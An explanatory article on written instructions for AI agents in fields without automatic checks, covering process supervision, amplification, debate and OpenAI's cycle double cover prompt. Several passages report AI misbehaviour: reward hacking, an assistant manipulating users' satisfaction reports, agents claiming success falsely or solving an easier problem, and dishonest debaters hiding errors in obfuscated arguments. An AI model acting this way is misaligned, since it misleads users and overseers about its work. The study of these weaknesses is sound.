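# Long written instructions for language-model agents in unfamiliar fields

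## What a long instruction is and what it is asked to replace

A long instruction is written guidance, roughly a page or more, in which a person tells an AI system how to work as well as what to produce. The system is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The guidance may cover which approaches to explore first, how to split a problem into smaller ones (decomposition), and how to check the pieces before reporting a result. People rely on long instructions most for work that has no automatic test for the right answer and that the model had little chance to practise in training, such as an open problem in mathematics or a consultant's plan for entering a new market. It is still unclear how far the instruction can replace the missing test.

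### Agents, harnesses and subagents

Long instructions are mostly given to agents. Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" at a developer conference in May 2025 (Willison, 2025).

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software assembles a prompt, the full text that the model receives, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or a final message to the user, which ends the loop. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from a user can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

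This cycle does not test whether the work is right. A message announcing success ends the turn even if the agent failed. Anthropic's *Glossary* for Claude Code, its coding agent, advises users to supply a check that the agent can run, because without one "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself".

The harness is the software that surrounds a model and provides its tools, memory, instructions and the loop it runs in. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* distinguishes this layer from models, which reason, and tools, which act. The term has since moved from engineering into policy. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* applies it to the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and keeps track of its state.

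An agent can also start and direct other agents, called subagents. In Claude Code, a subagent works on a delegated task with its own instructions and permissions, then returns a summary. This keeps long explorations out of the parent agent's working memory, but it also means the parent sees only the summary.

### How the writing reaches the model

Everything the model considers in one round has to fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. An instruction can enter the window through the system prompt, the task prompt or an instruction file. The system prompt is standing text that comes first and carries the most weight. Bolin gives the order of priority in OpenAI's interface as system, developer, user, and finally the model's own earlier messages. The task prompt is the user's typed request. An instruction file holds a project's lasting rules. ByteByteGo's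 *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that developers keep such files in the same repository as their code, under names like AGENTS.md. Claude Code adds its equivalent as a user message after the system prompt at the start of every session.

A Skill is a folder with a written procedure for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how it loads in stages. At startup, the system prompt contains only the name and description of each Skill. The model opens the full text if the description seems relevant to the task, and opens further files only as needed. This saves a good deal of space, but the model may miss guidance it needs because a Skill's poor description led it not to open the full text.

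Long runs fill the context window. The harness then compacts the context, replacing the earlier conversation with a summary. Claude Code rereads a project's main instruction file from disk afterwards, but instructions the user gave only in conversation may disappear, so it matters where the rules for a run of many hours are written.

None of these routes compels the model to do anything. An instruction is only text in the prompt, and its effect depends on the model's training. For actions that must happen, Claude Code has hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, such as after every file edit, regardless of what the model produces.

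### Why models follow instructions

After its first round of training, a language model has no strong tendency to follow instructions. It has learned to predict the next fragment of a web page, and a likely continuation of a question may well be another question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Forty contractors wrote good answers, which the researchers trained the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked competing answers from the model, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they trained the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred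 a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that their trained models could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in the training data. They took this as a sign that the models had generalised the notion of following instructions, but they probed this informally and did not measure it. Anyone who gives an agent a procedure for work that its trainers never foresaw is relying on this kind of transfer.

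Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers added training in which a program scores each attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a simple version. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The team avoided using neural networks as graders because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure by means that defeat its purpose. Even simple rules can reject a correct answer if it is in the wrong format, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

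Mathematics and code went furthest because they suit this kind of practice. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), a model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In support, Wei observes that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark that was hard to verify would have struggled to become popular, which weakens this evidence.

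Developers have since extended automatic scoring to medicine, law and finance, where one model grades another's answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Opinions differ on how good the grader must be. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a range of graders. One grader cost 45 cents per thousand medical tasks, against $133 for the most expensive reference grader, and captured on average 95% of the available improvement. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that weak graders in medicine and science rewarded large gains that stronger graders did not confirm, as answers became more complete but less factually correct. The results are compatible, since Plesner and colleagues also found that very weak graders did harm. But both teams used other models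 as the final reference, so training in these fields still relied on models' opinions of the answers.

Much everyday use of language models can't be checked with tests or answer keys. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of use involves open-ended tasks such as writing and advice, and reports that the gap in performance between these tasks and checkable ones has widened.

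### What verification costs and what it settles

Verification means testing whether a result is correct without relying on the agent's own opinion. The verifier is the program or person that runs the test. A second model with a rubric is a borderline case, because it is separate from the agent but may miss the same errors.

A programmer writes tests for a payroll program, each with an input and the expected output, and a computer runs them all in seconds, as often as anyone likes. A failed test reveals a fault, provided the test is sound. Passing every test is less conclusive, since the tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training by reward, names weak tests as a common failure in coding tasks and adds that a model can game a check even when it is easy to run, repeatable and exact.

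A proof in a formal language comes much closer to certainty. In Lean, the best known of these languages, a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls Lean's compiler the "supreme verifier" of mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for 167 years. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about. Translating the proof takes more work, because mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and somebody has to put the argument into Lean before Lean can check it. Until then, an expert has to check the proof by reading it, which may take weeks, and the expert may miss a gap.

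No such machine exists for a business plan. An experienced investor can read it and form a view, but another investor may disagree. Market results take years to arrive and come only once, under conditions that will not recur. A company can also fail with a good plan. Wei's nearest example is a novel diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Researchers could at least try the diet on many people at once, but a founder can't do that with a plan.

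"Hard to verify" therefore covers several different problems. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual division of tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Some checks only need more money or time. In other cases, people disagree about what a correct result would be. Even when a competent person could do the checking, there can be too much to check. MIT Sloan describes human reviewers going line by line through more code than any individual can audit, and notes that the code often ships anyway.

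### Three grades of unfamiliarity

The word "unfamiliar" is just as loose. The most unfamiliar fields are nearly absent from training, such as the internal software of a single firm or an instrument that one laboratory built for itself. No public text describes them, so the model has neither facts nor practice. *Beyond Manuals and Tasks* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduced part of this situation in a text game where an agent searches up to 12 rooms for a recipe, tools and ingredients. No manual could list where things were in a particular game. When a separate procedure explored first and wrote down what it found, the success rate of a simple agent using DeepSeek-V3 rose from 37% to 95%. The same agent using GPT-4.1 already reached 93% without this help. Cooking is a familiar subject, though, so the experiment shows the effect of missing facts. A field whose concepts the model lacks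 might be much harder.

The next kind of field is one the model has read about but has had no graded practice in. It may have read a great deal about hospital management, for example, without ever being scored on managing anything. One might expect written guidance to help more here than in a field where training has already drilled the procedure. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Skills raised pass rates by 51.9 percentage points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering, though the fields differ in other ways too. The category is also changing, because rubric grading now gives some models practice in medicine and law, but rubric scores are noisier than test-suite scores.

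The mildest grade is a new problem in a well-practised field. The model has used the methods many times on problems with known answers, but nobody yet knows the answer to this one. Research mathematics is the obvious example. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called them extraordinarily impressive, but reasoned that if models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, they would already have produced far more results, given their speed. *Calabi-Yau at 50* credited Google's Gemini with six of the ten problems in the First Proof set as of September. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, so any list of problems that models can't solve soon goes out of date.

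How familiar a field is to a model doesn't determine how easily its results can be checked. A game that no model has seen before can still report a win, while a new theorem in a well-practised field can rest on a prose proof that only a few specialists can judge.

### The jobs left to the instruction

A long instruction matters less when the agent has a verifier that is easy to run. The agent can make an attempt, run the check, read the error and try again. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) links this cycle to the rapid progress of agents on tasks with such a verifier. Without one, the person writing the instruction can try to compensate in three ways.

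One job of a long instruction is to direct the agent's search. An agent with tests can drop an attempt when it fails one. Without tests, the writer has to supply that guidance beforehand, by listing approaches worth trying, asking for several before the agent develops any of them, or setting conditions for giving one up. Cai and colleagues built a version of this into their exploration procedure, which recorded every missing fact about the game as "Unknown" and then planned around filling those gaps.

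The writer can also specify the steps. If nobody can judge the final result, the writer may still be able to describe a sound method, set the order of work, and divide the task into parts that the agent can solve and check one at a time. Judging or directing an agent by its steps is called process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which considers only the final result.

The remaining job is to tell the agent to check its own work. In a self-audit, the same model, or copies of it running as subagents, rereads the work and looks for errors. The case for this assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. Motwani and colleagues tested that idea on fiction by having small models write several stories for the same prompt, compare them in pairs and pick a winner. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, chose the winner over a single unselected story more than half the time, and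 the advantage grew with the number of drafts and the size of the model. The same researchers also found limits to a model's judgement. When they trained against a fixed rubric, the reward kept rising but the quality of the stories showed no consistent improvement. Picking the better of two drafts is also easier than finding out whether either one is correct, which is what checking a proof or a diagnosis requires.

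## The proposal to supervise the method instead of the result

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research organisation, argued for process supervision in an essay called *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They said that people can trust a result they cannot test if they understand every step that led to it and have good reason to accept each one. The early experiments on this idea, from 2018 to 2023, used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date, but the comparisons between methods are still useful.

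### Trusting a result because of its method

Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train the whole system on its final results, and nobody needs to understand its inner parts. At the other end, they divide the task into parts that people understand and supervise the work on each part. The essay's examples of the second approach come from ordinary science and engineering. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its plan and modules were well understood. Archaeologists date the first stone tools from magnetic traces in the surrounding sediment, although they cannot observe when the tools were made.

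The essay also sketches a procedure for finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The researcher clarifies the question, searches for papers, and discards any study that looked at people very different from that person, was not a randomised trial or a pooled analysis of trials, or had too high a risk of bias. If no studies survive, the researcher relaxes the question and searches again. Present-day prompts also tell models to break a task into parts, including the prompt behind an AI proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory.

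Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted this kind of system partly because results are hard to obtain for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research. They also feared that training powerful systems on results would eventually lead to reward hacking.

The telescope is a favorable comparison for process supervision, because engineers had tested its parts on the ground before launch. Process supervision checks the steps instead of the result, which helps only if the steps are easier to judge. A person can understand a step and endorse it even though it is wrong. The steps must also establish the conclusion, with none missing.

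### Amplification and factored cognition

The essay credits any new ideas mainly to Paul Christiano, who had served on Ought's board, and Jonathan Uesato. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) had proposed a training method called iterated amplification for tasks too large for one person to do or judge. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where evidence about how a design turned out takes ten years to arrive. A person splits the question into smaller ones about cost, usefulness and risk, gives each to a copy of an AI system, and combines the answers. The developers then train the AI to produce the combined answer directly. The improved AI assists in the next round, so the person can take on harder questions. Nobody supplies correct answers from outside, so the only standard is how the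 person divides the questions and weighs the replies.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. In one, the system had to find σᵏ(x), the position of item x after a fixed shuffle of 64 items was repeated k times. It could look up the effect of a single shuffle. A procedure split larger questions using the rule σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), so a question about 32 shuffles became two questions about 16. The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

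In these experiments, however, a hand-written program split the tasks. Christiano and colleagues said their results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The trained system may also reach its answers without following the decomposition used to train it.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the broader hypothesis that many small and mostly independent tasks can add up to sophisticated thinking. It gives the example of a person who has 15 minutes to answer a hard question and 100 fast copies of themselves to help, each also with 15 minutes. If every copy could call on 100 more, the second layer would have 10,000 helpers. It is an open question which problems such a group could solve.

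Ought tried this with people in a 2018 programming relay. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then handed the code to someone who had not seen it. The players solved some of the puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

A later experiment, described in Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), tested checking instead of solving. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review saw single steps and estimated how likely each was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

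The team analysed 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Of the arguments with two levels, 11 passed and 10 of those were for true claims, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed. The researchers had chosen the pass mark after seeing the data, and under another setting the share of passed claims that were true fell from 91% to 60%. It was also unclear whether two levels worked better than one.

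Ought's analysis of the mistakes has remained more useful than the scores. It covered nine false claims that had passed, and in eight of them the judges hadn't noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Neither showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history.

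### An early test of written decomposition

Amplification builds decomposition into training, whereas Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompts to decompose problems without training the model. Their method has two stages. In the first, the model splits a new problem into smaller ones, following a few examples in the prompt. In the second, it solves the smaller problems in order, with each answer added to the prompt before the next question.

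The best-known result comes from SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. The hardest version uses commands whose action sequences are longer than those in the examples. An OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family got 99.7% of these right after seeing 8 examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them. It got 16.2% when it saw the same 14 translations worked out step by step but didn't split the commands first.

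SCAN suits the method unusually well because the grammar of a command shows where to split it. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose much less, from 60.9% to 62.4%. The gain was larger on problems that needed at least five steps, from 39.1% to 45.2%, while accuracy on two-step problems fell slightly. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the problems it had previously failed if a person supplied a good decomposition. This didn't surprise them, since someone who can split a problem into parts they can solve has nearly solved it.

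The decomposition prompts also did not transfer between fields. Examples of splitting mathematics problems did not teach the model to split a common-sense question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Anyone writing instructions for an unfamiliar field therefore has to know how to split that field's problems, and perhaps nobody does yet.

### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

Zhou and colleagues changed only the model's input. Two other teams tested whether feedback on steps produces better models or better graders than feedback on answers.

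Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used the same collection of school mathematics problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. One model learned to imitate full written solutions. Another made its own attempts and learned from those that reached the right answer. The two models' final answers were wrong about equally often, 22.3% and 23.5% of the time respectively.

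Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitating model's and 19.8% of the other's. The raters disagreed a good deal, so these figures are rough. Checking only the answers would miss these errors. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day.

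The researchers then added reward models to choose among the imitating model's solutions. A reward model trained on human judgements of each step cut the rate of flawed reasoning to 3.5%. One trained only on whether final answers were right did almost as well, at 4.4%. This second model's ratings agreed with the human step labels more often than with the answer-based labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warned that mathematics is unusual in that wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. They recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback in most other cases.

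*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step feedback. The OpenAI team paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems. A reward model trained on these labels picked the best of many attempted solutions to each test problem, choosing a correct one 78.2% of the time. The model trained on steps beat one trained on final answers for any number of attempts, and the gap widened as the number grew.

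The two training sets differed in size and content, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of feedback varied. Step feedback worked better again, which they attributed to its precision, since a wrong answer shows only that there is an error, while a step label shows where the first one is. They attributed the earlier tie to scale, because Uesato and colleagues had labelled only 1,560 solutions and a small amount of step feedback performs about as well as a large amount of answer feedback.

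OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also claimed that the method has the benefit of training a model to reason in ways people endorse. Lightman and colleagues had not tested this, because they used the step labels to train the reward model and did not change the model that wrote the solutions.

Uesato's annotators had a reference solution, and Lightman's had the correct final answer. The studies therefore show that judgements of steps can add something to a known answer, but not how well people judge steps when nobody knows the answer, which is the situation Stuhlmüller and Byun cared about.

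Later research mostly avoided relying on human judges. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several ways to get step labels without paying people for them. One method, Math-Shepherd, rates a step by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often the model reaches the right answer. *LeanPRM* itself uses step labels from the proof checker Lean to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary prose. Both approaches still need an automatic test somewhere in training. Other developers went back to supervising final answers, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1 on mathematics. Stuhlmüller and Byun had expected this, and conceded that training the whole system on its results can almost always do better on any single measure.

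Research on other fields came later. Lightman and colleagues had said that nobody knew how far their result would extend beyond mathematics, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) still treated the question as open, offering its new dataset to help answer it. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) uses a step checker while a model answers questions about financial reports. The checker tests the arithmetic and the origin of cited figures without seeing the right answer. This is closer to what an agent needs in a field with no answer key, although a model can still use genuine figures and correct arithmetic to answer the wrong question.

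### How errors add up over twenty steps

Checking individual steps is worthwhile because small error rates compound. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Lightman's team also scored solutions by multiplying the reward model's estimated probabilities that each step was correct.

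A check that catches and repairs 80% of the errors lowers the error rate per step from 5% to 1% and raises the chance of complete success to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. This large gain from an imperfect check explains much of the appeal of telling an agent to audit every step.

The calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. Suppose instead that three of the five percentage points come from misconceptions that the checker shares and never catches, and that the check reduces the other two points to 0.4. Each step then fails 3.4% of the time, and the chance that all 20 steps succeed is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. Even catching all the other errors would raise it only to 54%. Repeating the same check can't raise it above that, but using a checker with different misconceptions might.

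Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few difficult runs, more runs come out entirely right than these figures suggest. A checker can also change correct steps to wrong ones, which lowers the success rate. Still, errors do compound in practice. Zhou and colleagues had a model join the last letters of the words in a list. It split the lists perfectly, yet its accuracy fell from 94% on lists of 4 words to 74% on lists of 12. An error rate of 2% or 3% per word is enough to reduce accuracy to 74% on 12 words.

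### Objections and replies

One objection, already present in the arithmetic, is that the worker and the checker may make the same mistakes. Ought tried using more checkers, which reduced some individual errors, but the group still didn't notice the evidence missing from the film arguments. A copy of the same model seems even less likely to avoid the original's mistakes, and agents have since approved wrong proofs in their own audits. Using a different kind of checker is more promising. A program that recomputes a sum isn't affected by a model's misunderstanding of accounting, but programs can test only some parts of the work.

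Some problems are also hard to divide into parts that can be judged separately. In Ought's experiment, judges rejected several true claims because the evidence was spread across a long passage. A critic might spend a paragraph describing scenes that make a film sound good without ever calling it good, and no short quotation would convey that. In other cases, a quotation seemed to support a claim that the rest of the review ruled out. Ought expected larger arguments with more steps to help, but had not tested this.

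Christiano and colleagues replied more generally that decomposition doesn't have to be efficient, as long as a group of assistants does somewhat better than one assistant alone. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of an AI trained only to solve the problem would not have. This is a reasonable defence of amplification, where training can build on a small improvement round after round. It is a much weaker defence of a written instruction that an agent follows once, because work that is 10% better may still be wrong, and nobody will know.

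A third difficulty is that experts know things they cannot write down. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), observed that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from having seen hundreds of similar cases. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of computer chip layout. Measuring a finished layout's power use and area doesn't require knowing what makes a design good, but supervising the design process requires detailed expert knowledge.

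Defenders of process supervision can answer that people may be able to demonstrate knowledge they cannot explain. In amplification, the AI learns from how an expert weighs the answers, including value judgements that the expert never states. Uesato and colleagues also suggested giving human supervisors more training and better tools. A person writing a long instruction can include worked examples, but otherwise can convey only what they can put into words.

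The last objection applies even when someone has written every step down. Barnes and Christiano ran debates in which two people defended opposing answers to a physics question before a judge who knew less physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could say where. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In their formal version, a debater defends a false claim F by choosing another claim A that is as likely to be true as false. The debater then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, only the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, only the second is. An opponent who is certain that F is false but knows nothing about A can't tell which one to attack. The debater can then defend each assertion with two more in the same way, so that one of four is wrong. After ten rounds there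 are 1,024 assertions and still only one error. Someone who checked 50 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

An honest argument can be as long and have as many steps as a dishonest one, so the judge can't tell them apart by length alone. An expert may sense that something is wrong but be unable to explain it to the judge. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem affected amplification as well as debate. They also thought it could arise without a deliberate liar, because they expected training on questions with no known answer to reward whatever sounds plausible to the human supervisor.

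Checking every step works for a 20-step argument, and Lean does it for very long formal proofs. Barnes and Christiano accepted that an argument is safe if it is short enough to search completely or robust enough to survive a few errors, but they believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-readable version of an AI's short computation can be too long for the AI to feasibly write out.

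Theorists have since looked for debate rules that would protect the honest side. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published work on one 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate. It lets an honest debater win without doing far more computation than a dishonest one, but the guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities assigned to their steps.

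## The instructions behind the cycle double cover proof

In July 2026 OpenAI gave a model two pages of instructions for a famous open problem in graph theory, and the model returned a correct proof. OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* contains the full text. Nobody knew a method that OpenAI could give the agents to follow, so most of the prompt explains how to run a search and when to distrust an apparent success.

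### The conjecture and the proof

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between them, called edges. A cycle is a loop along the edges that returns to its starting point without visiting any other vertex twice. A cycle double cover is a list of cycles in which every edge appears exactly twice. A graph can't have one if it contains a bridge, an edge whose removal would cut part of the graph off from the rest. A loop that crosses a bridge can only return by crossing it again, so no cycle contains a bridge. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a cycle double cover.

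Listing a triangle twice gives a double cover of it. The complete graph on four vertices, A, B, C and D, has six edges, one between every pair. The cycles A–B–C–D–A, A–B–D–C–A and A–C–B–D–A form a double cover. Each uses four edges, which makes twelve in total, two for each of the six edges. The edge AB, for instance, is in the first two cycles but not the third. Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, gives the same example and notes that two cycles would not be enough.

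Small cases like these are easy, but the conjecture covers graphs of every size. Press reports called it a 50-year-old problem, counting from papers of the 1970s. Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, puts its age at 80 years or more. The evidence is a 1987 letter in which the mathematician W. T. Tutte recalled that people had discussed the conjecture long before anyone published it, and pointed to his own related results from 1948.

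OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of its model that runs several agents in parallel. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, 64 subagents worked on the problem and finished in just under an hour. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* attributes the proof, which is less than three pages long, entirely to the model.

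The proof starts from a standard reduction to graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every vertex. It then uses a labelling, found independently by two mathematicians in the 1970s, that gives every edge a string of three bits other than 000. The three strings at each vertex add up to 000, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The aim is to replace each edge's string with a pair of strings, so that at every vertex each string appears on two edges or on none. The edges that share a string then form cycles, and since every edge has two strings, it lies in exactly two of these cycles. Three strings are enough for the four-vertex graph, and the edges that share each string form one of the three cycles above.

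Choosing suitable pairs around one vertex is easy, but every edge has two ends, and the choices made at those ends may not match. One can adjust the choices at each vertex by adding the same string to all of them, so the problem becomes whether some set of adjustments makes the choices match on every edge. This is a system of linear equations, and the proof shows that it always has a solution. A contradiction among the equations would require a certain count to be odd, but the count includes each relevant edge twice, once at each end, so it is even.

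Carmesin, in *The cycle double cover theorem*, confirms that the proof is correct and lists several independent formalisations in Lean, including one by Carmesin with two colleagues and another by OpenAI. Oum and Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, had also each worked through the argument and rewritten it for other readers. Some stronger conjectures remain open. The proof sorts the cycles into at most eight groups, one for each string, but mathematicians expect that five would be enough.

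Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called it "a very nice proof" that people could have found in the 1980s, The Decoder reports. Bloom suspected that a human would have tried the most natural labelling, seen the algebra fail, and concluded that the problem could not be that easy; the model instead kept trying small variations.

Bloom also complained about missing citations. The main ideas go back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which the reference list leaves out. Oum shows that this paper came close, using the same three-bit labelling to cover every edge exactly four times, where the conjecture requires two. Bloom assumed that the model had read this work, since models usually begin by searching the literature. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the agents' working, so outsiders can't check. The prompt contains no request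 to credit earlier research.

### What OpenAI told the agents

Nearly a third of the prompt defines the problem and what would count as solving it. OpenAI spelled out details that a mathematician might leave unsaid, such as that the graph may be disconnected and that two edges between the same pair of vertices form a cycle. It then listed results that would not count, including proofs for special kinds of graph, covers in which some edges appear more or less than twice, and computer checks up to a fixed size. Without such a list, a model may solve an easier problem and report that it has solved the original. The definitions mainly serve the self-audit, because a checking agent needs a fixed standard to judge proofs by. One commenter on the Hacker News forum guessed that the details came from earlier false proofs.

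OpenAI also told the agents to assume that a complete proof exists. This guards against the agents giving up. Mathematicians often find that models try to avoid open problems by pointing to past human failures, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The assumption also steers the agents away from looking for a counterexample.

Telling the agents to assume that a proof existed was risky. If the conjecture had been false, they would have spent the whole run looking for a proof that could not exist, because they had been told to return nothing else. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that people had probably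 made little progress on that conjecture because they believed it was true. An instruction to assume a proof would have led the model to make the same mistake.

The next group of instructions is meant to keep the agents' approaches varied. The root agent, which directs the others, could use up to 64 agents. OpenAI told it to begin with substantially different approaches and not to tell most agents which one currently looked best. Otherwise they might all adopt the same attractive but incomplete idea, and the extra agents would add little. The prompt names about ten kinds of approach, including "flow formulations", the family to which the three-bit labelling belongs. This was at most a small hint, because flows were already a standard tool for this problem, and Zhang had published a book on flows and cycle covers in 1997.

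Two agents can describe the same idea in different words, so variety is hard to judge from their descriptions. The root agent therefore had to keep a register of approaches grouped by mathematical idea and move agents away from crowded groups. It also had to keep several incompatible approaches going for multiple rounds, and share ideas between them only after each had developed enough to show its strengths and gaps. These rules direct the search, but they also specify steps by setting what the root agent must record and when it must act on it.

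Under a separate rule, the root agent must mark an approach as blocked if it depends on an unproved statement about as hard as the original conjecture, and must assign no more agents to it until someone proposes a materially new idea. The strong embedding conjecture is an example of such a statement. It says that any graph that stays in one piece when any single vertex is removed can be drawn on some surface, without crossings, so that the boundary of every region is a cycle. Each edge then borders two regions, so the boundaries form a cycle double cover. An agent that found this argument might report that it had only one lemma left to prove, but the strong embedding conjecture is still open for graphs in general, even now that the weaker cycle double cover conjecture has a proof.

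The rule may also discard good ideas too soon. If Bloom is right, the successful approach was a small variation on an obvious one that had failed. A root agent that applied the rule strictly might have refused to continue with it, because a small variation is hardly a materially new idea. Only the record of the run could show whether the rule helped, had no effect, or was ignored.

For the self-audit, OpenAI asked for adversarial agents, which try to break a proof rather than improve it, and gave them a list of specific errors to look for. One is counting a loop as a cycle when it uses an edge twice. Suppose two triangles are joined by a bridge. A walk can go around the first triangle, cross the bridge, go around the second, and cross back. If each triangle is then added once more as a separate cycle, every edge appears twice, including the bridge. The conjecture would then seem to hold for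 this graph, where it is plainly false. Another listed error is simplifying a graph in a way that creates a bridge, so the result for bridgeless graphs no longer applies to the smaller graph. Oum's version of the proof needs a known lemma to rule this out.

The list identifies where errors in this subject usually go unnoticed, which a general request to "check your work" would not. Someone had to know the subject well enough to write it. But the list can't give the checker an independent view. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that under the prompt, GPT-5.6 must produce a proof that will pass review by GPT-5.6, and that the process might even favour errors that this reviewer misses. Suppose an audit wrongly passes one flawed proof in a hundred. If the agents submit a hundred flawed proofs and the audit's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or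 about 63%. The risk of accepting a false proof therefore grows as the search continues without finding a real one.

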